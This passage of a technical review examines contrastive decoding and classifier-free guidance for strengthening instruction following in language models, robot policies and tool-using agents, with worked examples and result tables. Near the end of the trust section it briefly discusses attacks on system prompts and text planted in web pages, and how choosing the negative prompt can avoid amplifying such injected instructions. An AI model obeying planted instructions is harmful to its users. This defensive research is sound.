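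Suppose that only two tokens are possible and the instruction calls for the first. The model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 with the instruction, and 0.1 and 0.9 without it. At α = 1, their scores are 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 and 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4, which become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the first token is now the more likely one. The instruction alone raises the first token's odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of 6. The rule multiplies those odds by a further 6^α, so any α above about 0.23 puts the first token ahead.

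The rule would have an even larger effect after the eight replies of "EU", where the instruction raised the probability of "USA" from 0.01% to 10%. If "EU" is the only alternative, setting α to 1 would raise "USA" to about 99%.

If the predictions with and without the instruction are equal, the ratio is 1 for every token and the output distribution stays the same at any α, as Shi and colleagues point out. The method therefore can't help a model that ignores its instruction. It amplifies the effect the instruction already has, so it suits a model that uses its instruction but follows a stronger pattern. It will also amplify a misreading, because the ratio measures how much the instruction changed the prediction, not whether the change was right.

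In MemoTrap, one of the tests in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the text left out of the second prediction is an actual instruction. The prompt asks for a well-known saying with an unusual last word, such as a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early". The second prediction is based only on "Better late than", which strongly suggests "never".

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding, α = 1 |
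|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1% | 57.3% |
| LLaMA 13B | 23.8% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8% | 50.6% |
| FLAN-T5 3B, instruction-tuned | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| FLAN-T5 11B, instruction-tuned | 82.0% | 88.7% |

The models without instruction tuning gained most from the subtraction, but they still scored well below the instruction-tuned models decoded without it. Among OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gain grew with size. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they have memorised.

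In the other tests, the models answered questions using documents. When the answer in a document was replaced with a random name, LLaMA 30B gave that name in 37.7% of cases with the method and 9.6% without it. With unaltered documents, the method helped the models without instruction tuning but lowered FLAN-T5's scores by 1.5 and 3.0 points. FLAN-T5 had trained on these questions, so its ordinary predictions were probably hard to improve.

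### Guidance and negative prompts

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule from image generation. Generated images often fail to match parts of the text prompt. Classifier-free guidance predicts the image with and without the prompt, then moves the prediction further in the direction the prompt shifted it. Image generators must be trained for this with the prompt sometimes removed, but a language model needs no extra training because it can already continue a text whose beginning is missing.

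For a prompt c, the guided probability is

p̂(y) ∝ p(y | c)^γ / p(y)^(γ−1)

This is context-aware decoding with γ = 1 + α, applied to the prompt. Ordinary decoding has γ = 1, and the two-token example has γ = 2. Both methods apply the rule one token at a time and normalize the probabilities at each step, so they only approximate reweighting whole responses by how well the prompt can be inferred from them.

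One can also replace the prompt with a "negative prompt", which describes what to move away from, rather than leave it out. Sanchez and colleagues used this to make GPT4All, a small open chat model, follow system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's messages. The negative prompt was the model's default system prompt, which asks for "an appropriate response", while the new one might ask for a sad response. Because the two differ by only a word or so, the subtraction isolates the effect of that change.

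In blind comparisons with ordinary responses, people judged guided responses at γ = 3 better at following the system prompt 75% of the time and better at answering the user's question 52% of the time. From γ = 4, guided responses answered the question less well.

Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA 7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, but its score on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. In these tests c was the whole prompt, so higher scores don't specifically show better use of an instruction.

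Guidance also makes outputs less varied. A small programming model, CodeGen 350M, solved 11.0% of problems on its first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems at every tested guidance strength than without guidance. The model occasionally solved some problems without guidance that it never solved with guidance.

### Subtracting a damaged instruction

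Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, tested what happens when the second prediction comes from a bad instruction instead of no instruction. They write z for the model's scores for each token under the real instruction, on a log scale, and z̃ for its scores under the bad one. The model then picks the token with the highest value of

z − εz̃

with ε usually set to 0.3. When a model always picks the top token, this is the same as context-aware decoding with α = ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.43, except for the choice of negative prompt.

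They tried four kinds of second prompt on the 119 unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, without worked examples. One deleted some of the instruction's words and shuffled the rest, one left the instruction out, and one replaced it with a random word. The last told the model to always respond with the opposite of what it was asked. Three of the models below are Tk-Instruct models, versions of T5 trained on other tasks from the same collection. OpenSNI, a version of LLaMA, was also trained on the collection, but Alpaca was not. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with a reference answer.

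| Second prompt | Tk-Instruct 770M | Tk-Instruct 3B | Tk-Instruct 11B | OpenSNI 7B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 41.1 | 45.4 | 46.0 | 48.1 | 23.6 |
| Shortened and shuffled | 41.7 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 48.5 | not reported |
| No instruction | 41.8 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 31.2 |
| Random word | 41.8 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 30.9 |
| Opposite | 42.2 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 49.5 | 31.4 |

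Alpaca gained almost 8 points, while the models trained on the collection gained between 0.4 and 1.4. Much of Alpaca's gain may come from matching the style of the reference answers, since it had not learned their usual form.

Kim and colleagues emphasise that subtracting the prediction made with the opposite instruction worked best, and that the prompts that did most harm when the model followed them directly helped most when subtracted. But the opposite instruction beat leaving the instruction out by less than half a point on every model in the table. The opposite instruction is also the same sentence for every task, so it isn't a counterfactual instruction like those in CAST. On a second collection, subtracting the prediction made without an instruction raised the smallest model's score from 43.3 to 44.6, while subtracting the one made with the opposite instruction raised it only to 43.4.

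The averages don't show how much the effect varies between kinds of task. With the opposite instruction, the 3-billion-parameter model got better at word analogies (27.3 to 33.1) and at judging whether one sentence follows from another (46.5 to 50.5). It got worse at tagging keywords (58.1 to 55.1), rewriting questions (54.0 to 51.5) and extracting the overlap between texts (17.1 to 16.3), and slightly worse in two other categories. Unlike this model, OpenSNI got worse at word analogies (43.3 to 34.6).

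Kim and colleagues attribute the worse results on keyword tasks to the encoder, which represented the real and bad instructions similarly. Similar representations could explain why results did not improve, but not why they got worse, because subtracting an identical prediction leaves the top choice unchanged. A more likely cause is that the correct output in all three tasks consists largely of words from the input. The model would often repeat those words without any instruction, so the subtraction penalises correct answers.

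Some of the gains may also have little to do with the instruction. On true-or-false tasks, the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model often gave the same answer, such as "True", to nearly every question, and subtraction made its answers more balanced. If a model is biased toward "True" under any prompt, subtracting a prediction with the same bias will remove some of it, even if the model is no better at using the instruction.

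Two worked examples raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 45.4 to 54.3, far more than any subtraction did. Using subtraction on top of the examples added about half a point.

### System prompts

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful test on a fairly recent chat model, as part of a study of how well models obey system prompts. They used classifier-free guidance on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and usually made the second prediction from the user's messages alone.

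They also added a plausibility threshold from earlier work on contrastive decoding, which excludes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the full prompt. Without the threshold, a nonsensical token could score too high. Suppose the two-token example had a third, nonsensical token with a probability of 0.1% with the instruction and 0.0001% without it. Its score at α = 1 would be 0.001²/0.000001 = 1, giving it a third of the total probability. But the threshold can also exclude the intended answer. With "EU" at 90%, the cutoff is 9%, so "USA" passes at 10% but would be excluded at 5%.

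The table shows results at γ = 1.5 for the released model and for a version that Mu and colleagues trained further with instruction tuning and DPO.

| Test | Released model | With guidance | After further training | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic system prompts | 51.9% | 54.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| The same prompts, with examples of unrelated tasks | 63.3% | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
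| Rules that users try to break | 62.3% | 61.8% or 63.5% | 85.3% | 84.7% or 85.9% |
| A game of attacks on system prompts | 55.4% | 59.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| IFEval requirements in the system prompt | 66.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

(The rule-breaking test has two figures because the negative prompt left out either the whole system prompt or only the rules.)

The largest gain, 15 points, came in the test that placed 5 to 20 examples of unrelated tasks in the conversation. Guidance should help most here because the examples create a strong pattern, as the contrary replies did in Camassa and Shiller's experiment. The prediction made without the system prompt reflects that pattern, so subtracting that prediction reduces the pattern's effect on the output.

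At γ = 1.5, guidance hardly improved the model that had received further training. Sanchez and colleagues had expected guidance to act much like instruction tuning, but found that the two favoured largely different words, and suggested that they might complement each other. For system prompts, preference training seems to have made guidance mostly redundant. In a third of Mu and colleagues' preference pairs, the rejected response followed a different system prompt, making it a swapped-instruction negative. Guidance and training on such pairs both reward a response for fitting its own instruction better than another one, but training needs the extra computation only once, while guidance repeats it for every response.

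Their summary reports larger gains for the released model, partly because it uses the best γ for each test. The summary's ordinary scores also come from separate runs, in which the model scored only 47.3% on the realistic prompts and 54.9% on the rules. The plausibility threshold may explain some of this difference, since Mu and colleagues found that it helped modestly.

### Two prompts that ask for opposite behaviour

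Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, use a pair of prompts written for the behaviour they want. To make a model rely on a document, the positive prompt asks it to answer faithfully from the context, and the negative prompt asks it to answer from its own knowledge. The score for each plausible token is

log p⁺(y) − γ log p⁻(y)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities under the two prompts, and γ here is the weight on the negative prompt. The model runs on both prompts in parallel, and each chosen token joins both copies of the response. Otherwise the two responses would soon diverge and their predictions would no longer be comparable.

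In one of their examples, a version of Llama 2 was asked to name the official language of a Frenchman's country, after a prompt stating that France's official language is English. The statement cut the lead of "French" over "English" from 7.06 to 0.52 on a log scale, but the model still answered "French". Context-aware decoding would have changed the answer with an α of just 0.08.

The difference is smaller when the method is compared with well-written prompts. On questions with altered documents, Bi and colleagues compared their method with two prompts from earlier research that encourage a model to use its context. The table gives the share of responses that contained the document's answer.

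| Model | Ordinary prompt | Better of two earlier prompts | PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 74.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.9% | 74.4% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2% | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4% | 82.6% | 90.4% |

For all four models, better wording alone accounts for most of the improvement. The subtraction removed the memorised answer more consistently. On Llama 3, the share of responses containing that answer fell to 6.6% with the subtraction, compared with 21.0% and 41.4% with the two prompts.

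PromptCD also raised the rate at which Qwen2.5 7B resisted harmful requests, from 17.6% to 76.0%. The test compared PromptCD only with the unmodified model and two methods that change the model's weights, so it doesn't show how much a prompt asking for safe behaviour would have achieved without the subtraction.

### Guidance helps some prompts and harms others

Guidance can raise the average score and still do harm on some prompts, as Kim and colleagues' task scores suggest. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) examined this prompt by prompt in LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked response and fills in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The tests covered 13 kinds of requirement, such as including certain words, with 200 prompts for each.

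For every kind of requirement, the model succeeded on some prompts without guidance, needed guidance to succeed on others, failed on others because of guidance, and failed on the rest either way. So no single guidance setting was right for all the prompts, even within one kind of requirement.

They also derive a condition for when guidance helps. Let q be the probability that the finished response will meet the requirement if the model continues from a given next state without guidance. Let δ be the log ratio for that next state, and w the strength of guidance, which plays the same role as α. For small w,

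change in the chance of success ≈ w · Cov(δ, q)

The covariance is positive if the states that the prompt makes more likely are also the ones that tend to lead to success.

In the two-token example, guidance can either raise or lower the chance of success. The log ratios are 1.39 and −0.41, in natural logarithms. If the first token leads to success 90% of the time and the second 50%, the covariance is 0.17, and guidance with w = 0.1 raises the chance of success by about 1.7 points. If the success rates are swapped, guidance lowers it by the same amount. A model can't calculate this effect while writing, because q is unknown. Zhou and colleagues estimated such probabilities by completing the same partial responses many times.

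For the prompts that benefited, most of the gain came early. Zhou and colleagues estimated the point at which each prompt no longer needed guidance. For all 13 kinds of requirement, switching guidance off at that point worked about as well as keeping it on, even though much of the response was often still masked.

Something similar probably happens in models that generate text from left to right. If the instruction asks for Russian, the subtraction may help with the first few words. Once the response contains a Russian sentence, the model will tend to continue in Russian even without the instruction, so the two predictions become similar and the subtraction has little to amplify. A word limit, by contrast, matters most near the end of the response.

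### The cost of a second prediction

All these methods run the model twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. They need only one copy of the weights but must keep intermediate results for two sequences in memory. When a one-line instruction accompanies a long document, the second run has to process the whole document again.

Sanchez and colleagues compared guidance with using a model twice the size, which takes about the same amount of computation. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, and each approach did better on two of the other four. Guidance is therefore most attractive when memory is scarce. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter model with subtraction scored 46.7, slightly above the 46.0 of the 11-billion-parameter model without it. Switching guidance off early, as Zhou and colleagues did, would avoid much of the extra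 computation, but it requires knowing when this is safe.

The methods also require the model's probabilities for each token, so they don't work with a service that returns only finished text.

### Does the context deserve trust?

In the French example, the "faithful" answer was false. Context-aware decoding presumes that the context is more reliable than the model's memory, and Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, argue that this is often wrong. They put the existing methods into one family:

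q(y) ∝ p(y | x)^(1−τ) · p(y | c, x)^τ

At τ = 0 the model ignores the context, and at τ = 1 it decodes as usual. Values between 0 and 1 mix the predictions made with and without the context. Context-aware decoding uses τ = 1 + α, which gives the context more influence than it has in ordinary decoding. If the context is wrong and has already changed a correct answer to a wrong one, raising τ further only makes the wrong answer more probable.

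The paper's own method, adaptive regime routing, sets τ separately for each token. It compares the model's highest token probability with and without the context. If the model is more confident with the context, the method sets τ above 1, and otherwise below 1. The distance from 1 depends on how much the two predictions differ.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues first established which facts each model knew, then gave it a correct or incorrect document. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

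| Model's memory | Document | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware, α = 1 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 81.7% | 46.0% | 83.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.1% | 0.4% | 22.1% |
| Right | Right | 81.8% | 38.8% | 85.2% |

Context-aware decoding does little additional damage in the second row, which concerns the objection about trust, because the models already accepted almost every false document under ordinary decoding. The adaptive method recovers some correct answers, though it still fails in more than three quarters of cases.

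The losses in the other two rows are much larger, and they occurred when the document was right. Subtraction affected every token, including the ones that end an answer. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer and then went on copying the document. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too soon, for example answering "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark", and Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. Exact-match scoring exaggerates some of these errors because it counts an answer with extra text as wrong, but more lenient scoring also showed large losses.

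These results conflict with the original ones. With correct documents and α = 1, Shi and colleagues found that context-aware decoding raised LLaMA 13B's score from 22.3% to 33.6% on search questions. Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered Llama 2 13B's score from 46.5% to 30.4% on questions from the same source. The models and prompts differed, and the higher starting score left the method fewer errors to correct. At the least, the conflict shows that α = 1 is not a safe default.

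The adaptive method is safer for documents but does not clearly improve on ordinary decoding. Averaged over all the question sets, it raised Llama 3 8B's score by 5.2 points and changed the other three models' scores by less than 0.3 points. On the search questions, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

The adaptive rule also looks poorly suited to instructions. In the two-token example, the model's highest probability is 0.6 with the instruction and 0.9 without it. The rule would therefore move towards the prediction without the instruction, lowering the requested token from 40% to about 36%. "USA" would fall from 10% to about 7%. An instruction that goes against a strong habit tends to make a model less confident, and the rule then gives the instruction less weight. That may be sensible for a doubtful fact, but not for an instruction, because a user who asks for an unusual answer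 does want it.

How much to trust an instruction depends mainly on who wrote it, and the choice of negative prompt can reflect this. The subtraction amplifies only what the two prompts don't share. If both contain the same web page and only one contains the user's request, guidance strengthens the request but not any text planted in the page. Removing the whole prompt from the negative side would amplify both. Mu and colleagues did much the same as the first setup in the game of attacks, where they removed only the system prompt and kept the attacker's message in both prompts.

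## Run-time guidance for robots that ignore language

Roboticists, like language researchers, borrowed classifier-free guidance from image generation. *ACG* (2025) states the rule for robot policies, in which the instruction is the only input removed. In January 2026, Zhan, Chen and colleagues built a method on this rule in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*. A month later, in *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues introduced Counterfactual Action Guidance, which they say was inspired by classifier-free guidance. Their method compares the movement a VLA predicts when given its instruction to the one predicted from the images alone, then exaggerates the difference.

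### New requests in familiar scenes

To test the method, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot a different task that is feasible there. Of its 50 tasks, 15 involve objects that were only background during training, 10 involve other familiar objects, 10 have several steps, and 15 involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. They measure whether the gripper touches the named object and whether the robot completes the task. They also record both measures for the scene's original task, which shows where the arm went instead.

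OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 4.7% of trials and completed the new task in 0.4%, but completed the original task in 78.6%. For π0.5 the figures were 30.8%, 13.2% and 60.9%. LIBERO-CF has no suite based on the Goal tasks, which OpenVLA-OFT can hardly complete without an instruction, so the model's low scores don't mean that it ignores language everywhere.

Fang and colleagues also ran the original LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed at test time.

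| Model | Average with instruction | Average without | Spatial, without | Object, without | Goal, without | Long, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

The drop for π0 is hard to interpret because an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input. The scenes outside Goal mostly contain enough information to identify the task, since OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in at least 83% of trials there without an instruction. So π0 seems to need an instruction of the usual kind, but that doesn't show that it understands the instruction.

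A policy's success rate can rise without the policy getting better at following instructions. With a blank instruction, Zhan and colleagues raised π0's success from 25.2% to 63.4% and π0.5's from 50.1% to 70.5%. The policies had no request to follow, so they must have become better at guessing the task from the scene. If the method subtracts the prediction for a blank instruction, guidance has no effect in this test because the two predictions are identical, and the gain came from the fine-tuning.

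In another test, Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from the 15 scenes with background targets. Averaged over the three models, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. Having fewer objects in a scene also makes accidental contact with the right one more likely, but completing a task by accident is much harder. The policies could therefore do some of these tasks but usually didn't while the familiar object was in view.

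### Exaggerating the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance combines two predicted movements:

a_guided = a_vision + ω(a_instruction − a_vision)

Here a_instruction is the prediction from images and instruction, a_vision is the prediction from images alone, and ω is the guidance strength. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy.

Suppose the familiar mug is 10 cm to the right of the gripper and the requested bowl is 10 cm to the left. Given only the images, the policy moves the gripper 10 cm right. Given the instruction as well, it moves the gripper only 2 cm right, which is still away from the bowl. With ω = 1.5, the guided movement is 10 + 1.5(2 − 10) = −2, or 2 cm left. With ω = 2.5, the gripper reaches the bowl, and with ω = 3 it overshoots by 4 cm. If the instruction had no effect on the policy, the gripper would move 10 cm right at every ω.

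The robot's formula matches the language-model rule exactly when both predictions are bell curves with the same spread. Raising one curve to the power ω and dividing by the other raised to the power ω − 1 gives a bell curve centred on the guided movement. But a robot's prediction may have one peak for the mug and another for the bowl, and then the two rules differ. Guidance in a language model changes the probabilities of existing tokens, whereas the robot's formula can produce a movement that neither prediction contains.

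Fang and colleagues get the vision-only prediction either by running the same VLA without an instruction, which requires no training, or by fine-tuning a separate model on the same demonstrations without instructions. They set ω to 1.5 for most models and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT.

The next table gives averages over LIBERO-CF. Each cell shows the result without guidance, with the training-free version, and with the separate model. X-VLA is a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters.

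| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8%, 40.5%, 46.3% | 13.2%, 16.8%, 21.7% | 60.9%, 43.5%, 36.2% |
| π0 | 28.8%, 31.9%, 37.3% | 9.6%, 9.6%, 10.4% | 45.0%, 27.6%, 25.8% |
| X-VLA | 37.3%, 39.7%, 41.0% | 13.8%, 19.5%, 17.1% | 39.3%, 42.6%, 31.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7%, 5.8%, 11.3% | 0.4%, 0.9%, 2.1% | 78.6%, 76.3%, 41.0% |

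Contact improved for every model, but completion of the original task usually fell by much more than completion of the new task rose. Guidance often stopped the robot from wrongly doing the original task without getting it to complete the new one. With the separate model, π0.5 lost 24.7 points on the original tasks and gained 8.5 on the new ones.

### Results on a real arm

On a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene, plus one demonstration of each alternative task, or none if it involved a new object. They tested the version of their method that uses a separate vision-only model on six scenes, with ten trials per instruction. Overall success rose from 94 to 125 trials out of 180, or 17.2 percentage points, and choice of the correct target rose by 9.4 points. Success rose from 46 to 73 out of 120 on the alternative tasks and from 48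 to 52 out of 60 on the usual tasks.

The gains varied widely between scenes. When asked to put a cup on a plate or in a basket instead of stacking it, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with guidance and 4 without. But when three identical cups stood in a row and the instruction asked for the left or right one, the robot went for the usual middle cup in 12 of 20 trials with guidance, compared with 15 without it.

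A pouring task shows the difference between choosing the right object and handling it. The robot chose the requested drink in 19 of 20 trials with guidance and 15 without, but it completed the task in 8 trials either way.

### The cost of a stronger push

Raising ω reduced π0.5's and OpenVLA-OFT's reliance on the familiar task, but too much guidance made their movements less accurate. Overshooting is one likely reason. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a robot policy with similar guidance and reports that a large ω can make the motion too aggressive. The policy therefore rescales the guided movement to the size it would have without guidance, so that guidance changes only its direction.

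Even moderate guidance can hurt familiar tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who found that several VLAs return to memorised locations, tested the training-free version on π0.5 with ω = 1.5. Success fell from 96.7% to 87.7% on ordinary LIBERO, and from 70% to 8% on one long task. With a different base policy, *CofactVLA* (2026) reports 97.5% with this kind of guidance and 97.0% without it. It also argues that plain subtraction amplifies noise along with the instruction's effect.

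Zhang and colleagues confirmed the benefit of guidance on LIBERO-CF. In three of the four suites, they recorded which object the gripper closed on first. It was the named object in 17.7% of trials without guidance, 24.7% with the training-free version and 30.7% with the version that uses a separate vision-only model.

*AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for instructions that differ only in "left" and "right". When the instruction conflicted with the policy's habit, guidance raised the share of completed placements on the requested side from 27.4% to 50.3%, about what a policy choosing sides at random would achieve. When the instruction matched the habit, guidance raised the failure rate from 1% to 10%.

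### Why guidance barely helped OpenVLA-OFT

Fang and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA-OFT gained so little because its behaviour depends more rigidly on vision, which leaves less of an instruction effect to amplify. Guidance, like context-aware decoding, can't amplify an effect that doesn't exist, but Fang and colleagues don't test whether this explains OpenVLA-OFT's score. A direct test would measure the distance between the two predictions in each model and scene and check whether it predicts the gain.

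The training-free results fit the explanation. Even at ω = 3, guidance hardly changed which task OpenVLA-OFT performed. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model with changed requests, its gripper first closed at the original target's location in all 100 trials.

The separate vision-only model had a much larger effect, halving completion of the original task, but this needn't mean that it uncovered a hidden response to language. Write a₀ for OpenVLA-OFT's own prediction without an instruction. Then

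a_instruction − a_vision = (a_instruction − a₀) + (a₀ − a_vision)

The first bracket is the effect of the instruction, and the second is a difference between two separately trained models. Guidance amplifies both. Amplifying the second can disrupt the old behaviour without producing the new one, and OpenVLA-OFT still completed only 2.1% of the new tasks.

A small instruction effect can't be the only explanation, though. Of the three models in the language-removal test, π0 reacted most strongly to losing its instruction, yet its success on new tasks rose by less than a point. The effect also has to steer the robot towards the requested object, and Jiang and colleagues' tests with random sentences suggest that even a large effect may not do this.

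A robot may also fail to follow an instruction because it lacks the skill. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance cannot create a skill the policy lacks. They varied the number of demonstrations of four alternative tasks on the real arm. Over 40 trials, guidance raised successes from 3 to 8 with no demonstrations, from 8 to 20 with one per task, and from 22 to 30 with two. Without demonstrations, the whole gain came from one task, and the other three had no successes with or without guidance. These results show that guidance depends on what the policy has already learned, but not whether the policy lacked the skills or failed to respond to the instructions.

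Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing the limit, using their own method. They measured two effects on π0.5's predicted movement v: g, the effect of the object's name through the image, and d, the direct effect of the instruction on the action. Their guided movement is v + 5g − d, which strengthens g and removes d. When objects had moved, π0.5 reached the right one in 52.6% of trials with this guidance, compared with 22.0% without guidance and 26.6% with Counterfactual Action Guidance.

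The gain depended on whether the model could already find the object from its name. The method added 21 to 36 successful reaches per 50 trials for four objects whose names drew the model's attention to the right part of the image. It added none for a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name did not direct attention there. On π0, which had largely lost the ability to find objects from their names, it produced 6 reaches in 500 trials. The sample of objects is small, but this is good evidence that guidance can only strengthen a useful response that the model already has.

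Guidance can also strengthen the wrong response. Counterfactual Action Guidance reduced π0.5's reaches for a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been during training.

### Choosing what to subtract

For π0.5, replacing the training-free prediction with one from a separate vision-only model raised success on new tasks from 16.8% to 21.7% at the same guidance strength. The separate model had learned to act without an instruction, whereas the ordinary VLA was receiving an input it hadn't trained on. X-VLA, however, completed more new tasks with the training-free version.

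Image generators usually get both predictions from one model. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), removing the condition from 10% or 20% of training examples worked about equally well, and removing it from 50% was worse. But when Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with instructions randomly removed, it performed far worse with guidance than the unguided policy. On the tasks with background targets, contact with the named object fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. They conclude that this training weakened the policy's dependence on language, which is plausible because examples without instructions further train a policy to infer the task from the scene.

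The second model used for guidance can be trained differently from the first. In image generation, *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) improves guided images by replacing a fine-tuned model's poor unconditioned prediction with one from its base model or another pretrained model.

One can also subtract the prediction for a competing instruction. After a change of instruction halfway through a task, *DeRail* uses

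a_guided = a_new + λ Σⱼ (a_new − aⱼ)/dⱼ

where aⱼ is the movement predicted for competing task j and dⱼ is the gripper's distance from the usual path for that task. Only tasks with nearby paths count. In one simulated test, π0 completed the new task in 6.7% of trials without guidance, 23.3% when the method subtracted all other tasks equally, 35.4% when it subtracted only the original task, and 45.4% with the full formula. The first two guided versions used the best of five tested strengths, so a stronger push couldn't make up for a poor choice of what to subtract.

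The same problem can arise in a language model. Suppose a long report comes with an instruction to list only the dates, and the model gives a summary a probability of 60% and a list of dates 40%. Without the instruction, a chat model may mostly ask what the user wants, leaving 6% for a summary and 4% for the dates. The instruction makes both options ten times as likely, so guidance of any strength leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the prediction without the instruction instead comes from a model that has learned to handle such reports without instructions, it might give the summary 95% and the dates 5%. Guidance with α = 1 then raises the probability of the dates from 40% to about 89%.

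A cleaner second prediction may therefore help a language model more than a larger α, though the evidence comes from robots and image generators. The simplest approach would be to subtract the prediction for a competing instruction, such as a request to summarise the report. Fine-tuning a second model on the same documents and responses without instructions would be closer to what Fang and colleagues did. Their separate model raised memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 GB, but training only a small set of added weights worked almost as well. A language model could use the same main weights for both predictions and the added ones only for the second.

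## Language-model agents that use computers and tools

A language-model agent acts in steps through tools, a browser or a computer screen. At each step it receives the user's instruction, the current page and usually a record of its earlier steps. It then writes the next action. Demonstrations for these agents have much the same form as demonstrations for robots, pairing a single instruction with many steps.

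Here v is the page together with the record. On a shop's home page the user could want almost anything, so H(ℓ | v) is large. Once the agent has opened a past order and clicked "return item", the instruction is easy to guess. The record can also state the instruction directly, because many agents write a line of reasoning before each action, such as "The task is to buy a mug, so the next step is to click 'buy'." An agent that sees these lines can take its task from them instead of from the instruction. This is harmless until the user changes the request or one of the lines misstates it.

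So these agents could take the same shortcut as the robots, but it is less clear whether they do, because they start from language models that already use their instructions.

### What happens when the instruction changes

Roboticists have often replaced an instruction with another that was feasible in the same scene, but no one seems to have published an equivalent for web or screen agents.

One difficulty is that the original and altered runs can be compared cleanly for only one step. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, where it had to choose each action from a list. They removed the action it had chosen and ran the model again. At the next step, the new run picked the same action as the original only 28% of the time, and it was often on a quite different page.

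Chance is another difficulty, because an agent that samples its words may act differently on a second run even if the instruction stays the same. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, remove this source of variation by reusing the random numbers from the first run. The agent picks the token v with the highest value of

log P(v) + U(v)

where P(v) is the token's probability and U(v) is random noise from a fixed distribution, chosen so that each token wins with probability P(v). Suppose an agent gives "returns" a probability of 0.6 and "address" 0.4, and the noise happens to be 0.2 and 0.4. The totals are −0.31 and −0.52, so it clicks on "returns". If a new instruction changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the same noise gives −1.00 and 0.04, and it clicks on "address". An instruction-blind agent would have the same probabilities both times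 and would repeat its first choice exactly.

Farzaneh and colleagues use this to estimate what would have happened if an operator had worded a request differently. Their agent, Llama 3 8B, sets up a simulated 5G base station, and they also infer the random conditions in the network during the first run. Over 100 test cases, their estimates of data speeds had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the whole system again with the new request. They measure how well they predict the outcome, not whether the agent did what the new request asked, but the method would suit a proper test of instruction use.

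Aghzal and colleagues come closer to removing an instruction, although they study a different error. Of the agent's 2,071 choices, 32.6% were not on the list of available actions. Typically it tried to use something that would have suited the task, such as a search box on a page without one. To see what these choices depended on, the researchers added random noise to the model's representation of one part of the prompt at a time. Where the agent had written "Search", the word still had a probability of 0.67 with noise added to the task description, but only 0.33 with noise added to the action list.

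This looks a little like instruction blindness, but an agent that reads every request carefully could still write "Search", because it is a sensible first move for almost any task.

Their result on valid choices is more informative. Corrupting the list changed the agent's choice only when the chosen element appeared nowhere else in the prompt. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and recovered it from the record of its actions. If the record also restates the task, the agent can recover the task the same way, and removing the instruction may change very little. A removal test would therefore have to clear the record as well.

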